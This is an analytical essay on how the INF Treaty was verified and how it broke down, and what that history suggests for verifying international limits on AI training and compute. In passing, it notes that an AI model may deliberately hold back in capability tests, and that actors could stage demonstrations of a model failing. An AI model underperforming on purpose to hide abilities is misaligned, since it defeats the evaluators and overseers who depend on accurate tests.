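Getting the machine ready took more than a year and a half. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to put up the building, and American technicians then had to install and test the machine. It was ready in January 1990, but in late February Soviet officials raised new objections about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of the magnetic tapes. The objection about the tapes is understandable, since they would hold images of the inside of the SS-25, one of the newest Soviet missiles.

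On 1 March a car carrying a missile left the plant. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, and the Soviets refused because they did not yet accept that the scanner was ready. Both sides agreed to leave the car in a building inside the American compound, under constant American watch, while their governments talked.

On the evening of 9 March, the plant's officials announced that they were moving the missile out. Peterson declared that they were denying the United States its treaty rights, ordered photographs and asked the officials to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day without a scan, after the Americans had measured the cars by hand.

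The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from the two governments spent five days in Votkinsk working on the technical details and agreed on changes to how the machine would work. By the end of March it was scanning missiles.

Neither government withdrew over the dispute, and the Americans still saw inside one of the three missiles. But the dispute shows how long an inspected country can delay without openly refusing. The Soviet Union had accepted imaging equipment in December 1987, yet no scanner was in regular use until March 1990. Until then, the Americans relied on outside measurements and the eight openings a year. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency still listed the dispute in its February 1991 report to Congress on Soviet non-compliance.

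### The Soviet post at Magna

The United States was not making any permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Soviet Union had no equivalent reason to monitor an American factory. The treaty let it monitor one anyway, for the sake of reciprocity. Soviet inspectors went to Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987.

This was a private plant, still doing other work, in a complex that also made motors for current American long-range missiles. Between 400 and 500 vehicles left the monitored area each week. The company put a double fence around the area, and trucks with large loads had to leave by a single road past the Soviet post. The Soviets had the same right to an X-ray machine but did not use it. They checked large cargoes with a tape measure and a fixed rod. Anything at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II,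 which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, needed closer inspection.

The US government offered the Soviet inspectors a choice of permanent housing, and they picked a site in a nearby suburb. The complex cost $1.6 million and had a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Moscow Times (2012) reports that the missions at Votkinsk and Magna lasted 13 years, the maximum the treaty allowed.

Harahan writes that the plant at Magna, Utah, was the only American defence plant that had ever been under continuous Soviet inspection. The inspections there were probably of little practical value to Moscow, but they mattered more politically, since Soviet officials at Votkinsk regularly asked how the Americans were treating their colleagues in Utah, and progress at each post tended to depend on progress at the other.

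### A commission with no judge

The INF Treaty could not anticipate every dispute over details such as measuring rods and magnetic tape, so it created a Special Verification Commission to resolve questions about compliance and agree on ways to make the treaty work better. The commission met whenever either side asked, usually in Geneva, and the two delegations took turns chairing it. They met in private but published what they agreed, unless both preferred to keep it secret.

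The commission had no independent members and could not overrule either side. If the two sides disagreed, the question went back to their governments, as it did over CargoScan. The commission was better at routine work. In December 1989 it completed a long agreement on inspection procedures, which reduced the length limit at Magna to 3.25 metres. Such changes did not count as amendments, so they did not need US Senate approval.

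The commission continued after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving six new states with sites that the United States could inspect. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* records that Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took an active part in carrying out the treaty. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had one site each and, with the others' consent, did not attend the meetings.

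For routine messages, the two governments used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers they had agreed in September 1987 to set up, communications offices in Washington and Moscow with a direct satellite link. They used these to announce inspections, missile movements and eliminations, in more than three dozen standard formats.

### People and money

Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency on 15 January 1988. Its first staff, 40 military personnel and two civilians, reported to an empty office in Washington on 8 February, less than five months before the first inspections. Early estimates were that the treaty would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had helped to negotiate the treaty, had a staff of 188 and a budget of $29 million in 1987. The estimated cost was about four times that agency's budget, but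 only 0.04 per cent of the Defense Department's.

By the summer the inspection agency had about 120 staff, with fewer than 15 in Washington at times. It recruited officers who had served in missile units, former military attachés and Russian linguists. Each side could list up to 200 inspectors, and the other side could object to names on the list. A second list, also limited to 200 people, covered the posts at the factories.

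Transport took a great deal of effort. The US Air Force flew 85 missions into the Soviet Union in the first 60 days. One team left Washington in August 1988 to watch eliminations at two sites in Kazakhstan and Siberia and then inspect an empty base near the Pacific. It returned five weeks later after travelling about 37,000 kilometres.

### What the inspectors could not see

The inspections confirmed that the two countries had destroyed what they declared. No hidden SS-20 has been found since. In 1988 Lajoie claimed only that an inspector came back with more confidence about compliance "at that particular site". Shultz had likewise told the Senate that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification."

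The main gap in the inspections was anything undeclared, as the SS-23 missile showed. In October 1989, the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its declared SS-23s, which Gorbachev had given up over his generals' objections. In March 1990, after the fall of the Berlin Wall, the East German government disclosed that its army had SS-23s. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them too. Moscow said it had handed over the missiles before signing the treaty, but it had not mentioned them during the negotiations.

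American inspectors had been working in East Germany and Czechoslovakia since the summer of 1988. That July, Kelley took a team to Hranice, a former Soviet missile base in Moravia. A Czechoslovak army unit had moved in, and he even checked its vehicles at random. He could inspect Hranice because it was on the Soviet list, but he had no right to visit a base that had always belonged to the Czechoslovak army.

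It is hard to say whether the transfers broke the treaty. Each party had promised to eliminate "its" missiles, and Moscow could argue that these belonged to its allies. The United States had used much the same argument to keep West Germany's Pershing IAs out of the treaty. Unlike the transferred missiles, the Pershing IAs were public knowledge. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency sent Congress a separate report on the SS-23s in September 1991.

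The states that owned these short-range missiles decided on their own to destroy them. Richter writes that West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria did so between 1991 and 2002, and that INF inspectors verified none of the destruction.

A right to inspect "any time and place" might have helped uncover the SS-23s if it had covered the allies' territory and the Americans had known which sites to inspect. A team of ten inspectors with 24 hours at a site needs intelligence from satellites or spies to know where to look, and no such intelligence about the SS-23s led to a challenge before the East Germans disclosed the missiles.

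Although the treaty had no end date, the right to make short-notice visits and to keep posts at Votkinsk and Magna expired after 13 years, in mid-2001. After that, each country relied on its own intelligence, including when Russia developed the cruise missile that led the United States to leave the treaty.

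## Whether limits on AI could be inspected

INF inspectors counted missiles, measured canisters and watched factory gates. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement would have inspectors do similar work with chips and data centres. The comparison works fairly well for hardware but much less well for trained models, which are the main thing an agreement would be meant to control.

| Task under the INF Treaty | Counterpart for AI | How far it carries over |
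|---|---|---|
| Declare every missile, launcher and base | Declare chips and data centres | Well, though there are millions of chips |
| Watch the gates of a missile factory | Follow chips from the few plants that can make them | Well, but most of the plants are in third countries |
| Inspect declared bases | Inspect declared data centres | Partly, because looking at a chip does not reveal what it is computing |
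| Look for undeclared missiles | Look for hidden data centres | Well for large sites, badly for small ones |
| Destroy missiles in front of inspectors | Delete a trained model | Not at all, because the owner may have kept a copy |

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) is an early attempt to compare nuclear inspections with possible inspections of AI. Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford, reviewed inspections under agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet arms limits, and test bans. He found no known major failure by the strongest system in each group, and he includes the INF Treaty's system among these. That is slightly generous if the undeclared SS-23s in Eastern Europe count as a violation. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. Iraq nearly developed a bomb while international inspectors were concentrating on the nuclear facilities that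 governments declared.

Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame, provided governments prepare. By his rough estimate, inspections would cost no more than nuclear ones. He recommends developing ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and early creation of a limited inspection system whose powers governments can extend in a crisis. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the Soviet Union and the United States inspected each other's intermediate-range missile bases before either allowed inspections of its long-range missiles.

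### Declaring and tracking chips

An agreement would have to cover both new chips and the chips that companies already own. New chips would be easier to cover because, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe in *How to Catch a GPU*, they depend on very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, partly because the parties could halt production if all else failed. They also think that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

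American inspectors watched a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, but most of the plants that make AI chips are in countries that would not be main parties to an AI agreement. The INF Treaty raised a smaller version of this problem, which the United States solved through a separate agreement with the five European countries that hosted its missiles. Such an agreement with Taiwan would be harder, since Beijing does not accept that it is a country. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States, without having joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest something similar for chips.

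Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch used public sources to trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it has located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. It attributes 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. By comparison, the INF inspectors' 1988 count of missiles and equipment was within 90 items of the declared total.

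Governments could narrow the gap with methods they might want anyway for enforcing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists several. Officials can already check whether a buyer's stated use for its chips fits its line of business. They could also audit how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer, which would be new and more intrusive. Another new method would time a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since the delay could have other causes. The paper treats export enforcement as a chance to test tools that a treaty might need later.

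Cloud companies could report on their customers, as banks do under financial regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers this comparison but notes that an organisation running its own chips does not go through an intermediary. A military laboratory would probably run its own chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Suppose a declared data centre holds 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so the site can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 30 days. Checking a compute threshold starts with this total.

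The operator then hands over records of what the site did that month. They might show that it spent most of its time answering customers' questions with an existing model and the rest training a small one. Inspectors compare the records with outside measurements, such as the site's power use and the traffic between its chips. If the declared jobs account for only 80 per cent of the computing estimated from those measurements, the operator has to explain the other 20 per cent.

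The records could still be false, so inspectors would repeat a sample of the calculations. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would choose an interval, load the earlier copy onto computers they trust, run the declared code on the declared data and check whether the result matches the later copy. They would not need to repeat much of the training, because if 5 per cent of the intervals were false, repeating 60 chosen at random would catch at least one false interval about 95 per cent of the time.

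Ideally, the chips would provide the records themselves. A chip with a built-in secret key can sign a statement of which program it loaded, and an outsider can check the signature without reading the program. Some chips already have features of this kind because customers want protection against hackers. Chips used to verify a treaty would need stronger protection, since the chip's owner might be the one cheating and would have years of unsupervised access to the hardware.

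In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues combine these techniques with older ones into six approaches, which they call largely independent. They interviewed 18 experts and considered only AI work that uses thousands of chips for months.

| Approach | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers may not be trustworthy |
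| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power and similar measurements, backed by repeated calculations | Needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
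| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually become confident in such a system. But they expect that a determined state could get around the first three approaches until researchers make substantial progress, and much of the equipment does not exist yet. The other three approaches are available now, but their results are uncertain.

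If each of the six approaches had an even chance of catching a violation, and the six were independent, a violator would escape them all one time in 64. But whistleblowing, interviews and human spying could all fail for the same reason, for example because a government had picked a small, loyal team. If those three succeeded or failed together, the violator would escape one time in 16.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. These records would give inspectors raw evidence of how a known site was used. The paper does not cover undeclared chips.

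### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations (10²³ for further training of an existing model), monitor those above 10²², and put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Much of the draft is about closing loopholes in these limits. Operations are counted either at a standard precision or in the number format actually used, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer could not lower a run's total by changing the format. Training includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, and any later adjustment of the model. Chips count as one group if they share a site, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job over a slower network. The draft uses that speed because it is faster than ordinary internet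 connections.

At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. They would try to determine whether a site was running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. If they could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Shutting the chips down is a crude but reliable method, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it the reason monitoring declared sites is feasible.

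Under Article III, the Executive Council must approve inspections at short notice, and it acts only by consensus. Read on its own, the article would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. The INF Treaty, by contrast, gave each side a quota of inspections that the other could not refuse.

The low limit also requires very accurate monitoring. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations would use only 4 per cent of a month's capacity at the data centre with 10,000 chips, and 0.4 per cent at the one with 100,000, so a small error in the power readings could hide it. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their ban at 10²⁷ operations, and a run of that size would occupy all 10,000 chips at the smaller centre for more than three years.

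### Hidden data centres

The same difference appears when the data centre is secret. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on detection with the time such a site would need to reach each limit, assuming its chips run at half their top speed.

| H100s or equivalent | Appearance from outside | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months | 640 years |
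| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size | 56 hours | 6 years |
| 100,000 | Very large and hard to conceal | 6 hours | 8 months |

A satellite can usually pick out a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten base this on a single study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of the data centres in the study were not trying to hide them. If a government did try to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

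A ban at 10²⁴ would therefore depend on finding sites that satellites can't distinguish from a small office block. One alternative is to ensure that no spare chips are available to fill such sites. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips already in circulation when the agreement began, and those would eventually wear out. However, a million missing chips would still be enough to fill 10,000 containers.

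### What the hardware does not reveal

When a Soviet crew blew up an SS-20, the inspectors knew that the missile was gone, but nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a trained AI model, because a model is a file and even a very large one fits on a few portable drives. An agreement would therefore have to stop developers before they finished training a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say that if such a model already existed, governments would also have to control the running of models.

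The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. An inspector may find 10,000 chips running an existing model, which MIRI's draft allows, and see no difference when the model's answers are used to train a stronger one. Reinforcement learning is hard to tell apart from ordinary use because much of it consists of having a model attempt problems.

An AI model's abilities are even harder to inspect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that INF inspectors could tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nuclear verification relied on physical measurements like this, which experts on both sides could repeat and accept. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing equivalent for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet say conclusively what a model will do.

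Testing can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. A model that fails to break into a computer network during a test may have been prompted badly or may have held back, and better tools or more practice might bring out the ability later. The range of the SS-23 missile was disputed in a similar way, but engineers could calculate an upper limit from the missile's size and fuel.

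Even a perfect test would leave open what inspectors should test for. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might verify that a model scored below some threshold without anyone knowing whether that threshold kept people safe.

### A limit that weakens with time

The INF Treaty set its range limits in kilometres, so they meant the same thing in 1991 as in 1987. A fixed limit on training computation would allow more capable AI systems over time, because developers get more ability from the same computation as they find better methods and data.

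Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a run at a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after one year what would have required 3 × 10²⁴ when the agreement began, and after two years what would have required 9 × 10²⁴. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a fixed limit L permits the equivalent of L × gᵗ after t years, so the parties would have to lower the limit to L ÷ gᵗ to keep it equally strict.

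The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the threshold of the proposed ban. If training efficiency tripled each year, developers could legally train a model that matched it after about 15 months.

| Yearly gain | Effect of a fixed limit after two years | Limit needed by then to match 10²⁴ at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 3.5 times | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²³ |
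| 6 times (invented, for comparison) | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²² |

The lowest rate comes from an experiment by Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 44 times, or about 1.9 times a year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, one hundred-thousandth of MIRI's limit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones, so efficiency may well have risen faster at the frontier.

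It may also have sped up this year. In November OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The measure is called loss, and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

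This does not mean that efficiency is growing seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more computation, which a threshold would prevent. A forum user, gw (2026), offers an ordinary explanation for the jump in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power all at once. If so, the pace may not last. This would still be a problem for a treaty, because a laboratory that obeyed a compute limit could save up research and use it all in one legal run. As an example of a gain this large, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

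MIRI's draft deals with the problem in two ways. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. The draft would also restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors might check compliance. Their job would be easier because testing ideas takes computing power and few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such people, few enough to interview. But they also expect AI to automate much of this research, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

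Lowering the limit would make hidden sites harder to find. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that chips keep improving during a pause, so a secret project would need less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier. In his model, the other side's time to respond shrinks until the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than a country gains from the agreement. He calculates that halving the cost of monitoring would postpone this point to month 31.8. The exact month depends on his assumptions, but the result is a reason to avoid a treaty with fixed limits and no expiry date.

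An agreement could also limit the result of training instead of the computation used. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures to propose common limits, based partly on loss, that laboratories would not cross until they could monitor their models better. A better algorithm could not weaken such a limit unnoticed, because it would produce a lower loss. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss figures are hard to compare between companies because they depend on each company's data and how it splits text into pieces.

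Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures but argued that loss should not be the only basis for a limit, partly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. In his example, as given in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, and that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

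Pachocki and Kaplan are discussing voluntary limits among American companies. Between rival governments, the incentive to fake a bad score would be stronger.

### Inspection and secrecy

Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Andrew Coe have studied why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary of their theory, a government needs to see enough of its rival's activities to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access may expose weaknesses that the first government could exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection sufficiently assures one side without exposing too much of the other, and sometimes no such level exists. The United States came close to this situation in 1987, when it dropped its demand for inspections at "any time and place" after Moscow accepted it.

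Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" where the conflict is sharpest. Inspectors would have to look closely to tell military work from civilian, and they would then see much that has nothing to do with the agreement, since the same data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency. Intermediate-range missiles were mostly easy to identify and could be inspected without exposing much else, although the resemblance between the SS-20 and the SS-25 caused some difficulty.

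A list of data centres would be sensitive, because an enemy could use it to choose what to bomb or hack. Baker responds that the superpowers exchanged the coordinates of their missile bases. That is a good answer for the largest data centres, which satellites can see anyway, but a weaker one for small military ones. The INF Treaty also emptied the bases on its lists, whereas a declared data centre would remain valuable for years.

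Daley's main argument is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. More access provides more assurance but exposes more secrets, and restricting access to protect those secrets leaves more doubt. Better AI tools for analysing inspection data catch more violations but also let inspectors infer more about everything else. Detailed power readings, for example, might expose a secret training run, but with good enough analysis they might also reveal the size of a company's new model or when a military customer is busy. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use whatever doubt remains to demand still more access, which starts the cycle again.

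Supporters of verification reply that inspectors don't need to see the secrets. Before an inspection, a developer could hand over a short digital fingerprint of each saved copy of its model, from which nobody could reconstruct the model. Inspectors would pick an interval between two saved copies, and a sealed computer that both sides had examined would repeat the calculation for that interval and check it against the fingerprints. The computer would report only "match" or "no match". The neutron detectors similarly distinguished one missile from another without anybody opening a canister.

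Privacy-preserving checks would ease the conflict considerably at declared sites, if they worked. But both governments would have to trust the sealed computer, and its chips would probably come from one side or its allies. The dispute over CargoScan suggests that an inspected country could spend a long time raising objections to such a machine. The checks would also do nothing to find undeclared sites, which only spying and more access could address. Daley finds this kind of hardware promising, and his warnings apply to the doubt that would remain after it was installed.

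### Which limits could be checked

| Limit | Could inspectors check it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared data centres above about 10,000 H100s | Mostly, now, by satellite and chip records | Deliberate concealment |
| Every new AI chip goes to a declared site | Soon, with access to the factories | Consent of Taiwan and other producers |
| No training run above 10²⁷ operations | Soon, with inspectors in the data centres | Secrecy, and better algorithms |
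| No training run above 10²⁴ operations | Perhaps, after several years of research | Small hidden sites and small errors in accounting |
| No research that advances frontier AI | Only weakly, through interviews and informants | Automated research |
| No model with a given dangerous ability | No known method of proving it | Tests cannot prove that an ability is absent |
| No remaining copies of a banned model | No known method | Files are easy to copy and hide |

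Governments could start with the first two rows without settling what AI companies may build. One of the proposals to ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations would also cap the speed of any single group of chips at 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s. Satellite detection becomes reliable at roughly this size. The cap would slow the largest projects, and inspectors could enforce much of it by counting chips and buildings, as INF inspectors counted launchers.

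A training limit of 10²⁷ operations is far easier to enforce than MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, but it would allow training runs hundreds of times larger than DeepSeek-R1's. Enforcing the lower limit would require inspection methods that do not yet exist.

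## How the treaty broke down, and what would strain an AI agreement

The United States says Russia began work on a forbidden missile within a few years of the last INF inspections in 2001. It did not accuse Russia publicly until 2014, and it stayed in the treaty for another five years while the two governments argued about the missile's range.

### A missile tested in two halves

The missile was the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile from the Russian design bureau Novator. The United States made its fullest public case in late 2018, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said that Russia had started developing the missile in secret, probably by the mid-2000s, and had finished testing it by 2015.

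The tests exploited an exception in the treaty that let a party fly a cruise missile any distance from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. Russia was also testing permitted cruise missiles at the same site, and Coats thought it had probably expected those tests to help conceal the violation.

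American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service. They began telling members of Congress about it in late 2011, raised it with Moscow in 2013 and published a formal finding in July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, written just after the finding, suggested that it may have taken so long because intelligence analysts disagreed for years about the missile's range, or because the early flights stayed under 500 kilometres. Coats's later account also points to the difficulty of proving that the missile on the truck was the one that had flown so far.

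Some Republicans suspected that the Obama administration had, for political reasons, kept quiet about Russian cheating until after the Senate voted in 2010 to approve New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Ford (2025), in *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts*, recalls this suspicion but says that people who worked on the intelligence told him the analysis simply took a long time. Christopher Ford was a Senate aide during part of this period, ran arms control policy at the National Security Council in 2017, and was an assistant secretary of state when the treaty ended.

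### Why nobody could settle the range

Under the treaty, a missile's range was how far it could fly before its fuel ran out. Only Russia could directly measure this for the 9M729. The United States could watch test flights, but a missile can be tested at less than its full range.

American officials gave Moscow the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but published very little of their evidence, presumably to protect their sources. Russia denied for years that any such missile existed, and according to Coats it kept asking for more information to learn how the Americans had detected the tests. Ford revealed the missile's Russian name, 9M729, in a speech in November 2017. Russia then acknowledged the missile but said its range was legal. Deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov later said that it had flown to its maximum range in September 2017, covering less than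 480 kilometres.

The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 but made no progress. It had no independent members to settle the dispute and no inspectors' findings from after 2001, so each delegation could only repeat its government's account.

In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not fly a banned distance, if the United States demonstrated that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and told Russia to destroy the 9M729 and its launchers. A week later Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists, and said the 9M729 was slightly longer than a permitted missile because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. US and NATO officials stayed away, partly because observers could not tell from a canister on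 the ground how far the missile would fly.

Alexey Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist, thought experts could have settled the dispute fairly quickly if the two governments had wanted them to. In *The Danger of Withdrawing From the INF Treaty* (2018), he proposed that American inspectors visit the missile units at short notice and measure the launch tubes or the fuel sections. Measuring the tubes would have proved little, since Russia had an explanation for the extra length. The fuel section would have been much better evidence, but inspectors would have had to look inside a new Russian missile. Arranging that kind of inspection at Votkinsk had taken more than two years, even though the Soviet government wanted the treaty to work.

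Russia also made charges of its own, and Arbatov considered how the two sides might have resolved each of them.

| Russian charge | Arbatov's view |
|---|---|
| The United States tested its missile defences against target missiles of intermediate range | The treaty allowed this, but the parties could limit how many targets each kept and how often it launched them |
| American armed drones could fly more than 500 km | Drones did fit the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, but they return to base like aircraft, so the parties should rewrite the definition |
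| The Mk 41 launchers at the US missile defence base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles | The hardest charge to resolve: the United States could use a visibly different launcher or let Russian inspectors in, if the host countries agreed |

The charge about the launchers in Romania had some technical basis. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) explains that the US Army has since introduced Typhon, a ground launcher that uses a variant of the Mk 41 and can fire Tomahawks. This shows that the design can be adapted to fire Tomahawks from land, but not that those launchers ever held anything except interceptors.

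An AI agreement would be open to similar evasion. A developer could divide a forbidden training run into stages that each looked permitted, and MIRI's draft separately limits further training of existing models partly for that reason. Disputes about what a model can do would be even harder to settle than disputes about a missile's range. A government accused of hiding a dangerous model could stage a demonstration in which the model failed, and its rival would have no more reason to accept that as proof than the Americans had to accept the canister.

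### Withdrawal and the missiles since

In 2017 the Trump administration tried to repeat the dual-track decision. It began research on American ground-launched missiles, but not the production or flight tests that the treaty banned, and restricted exports to Novator and another Russian manufacturer. In 2018 it announced plans for a nuclear cruise missile on submarines and said it might reconsider them if Russia complied. The announcement quoted George Shultz on how NATO's missiles had given Moscow a reason to negotiate.

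Russia kept deploying the 9M729. The pressure may have been too weak, since the new American missiles were still years from service. But Arbatov reports that Russian leaders had doubted the treaty's value for a decade and left it off their 2016 list of arms control agreements they intended to honour. Gorbachev had wanted to get rid of these missiles, while Vladimir Putin's government seems to have preferred having some. McGuire's plan for "maximum pressure" on China has the same weakness, because it assumes Beijing would respond to a growing American lead by wanting limits.

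Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the charge against Russia that December. Ford writes that France and Germany had long held out, partly because Washington could not show them all of its intelligence and partly because they did not want to admit that the treaty had failed. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019, both countries suspended their obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States test-fired a ground-launched Tomahawk. It could do this so soon because the missile already existed and the treaty had never banned research.

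Putin promised in 2019 that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2020 Putin also proposed inspections in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for inspections of the American launchers in Romania and Poland. By January 2022 Washington was willing to discuss new limits, but it broke off the talks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

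Russia dropped its moratorium on deploying INF-range missiles on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry said the conditions for restraint had vanished (TASS, *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment*), citing American deployments in Asia and the Pacific, among other things. Russia and the United States have both continued to add missiles.

| Weapon | Owner | Range | Deployment |
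|---|---|---|---|
| 9M729 cruise missile | Russia | Over 1,200 km, by Ukraine's account | Four battalions by 2019, possibly five since |
| Oreshnik ballistic missile | Russia | About 3,500 km | First fired at Ukraine in November 2024; units in Belarus by September 2026, by Ukraine's account |
| Typhon launcher with Tomahawks | United States | Up to 2,500 km | Exercises in the Philippines in 2024 and Australia in 2025 |
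| Tomahawk cruise missile | Germany | Up to 2,500 km | Purchase agreed in July 2026 |

The Oreshnik is the closest successor to the SS-20. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) describes it as the first two stages of an intercontinental missile with a new payload of up to six nuclear warheads. In December 2025, Lewis's team used satellite images to identify a former airfield in eastern Belarus as the missile's likely base. *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (Murdoch, 2026) cites Ukraine's intelligence chief as saying the first units had arrived.

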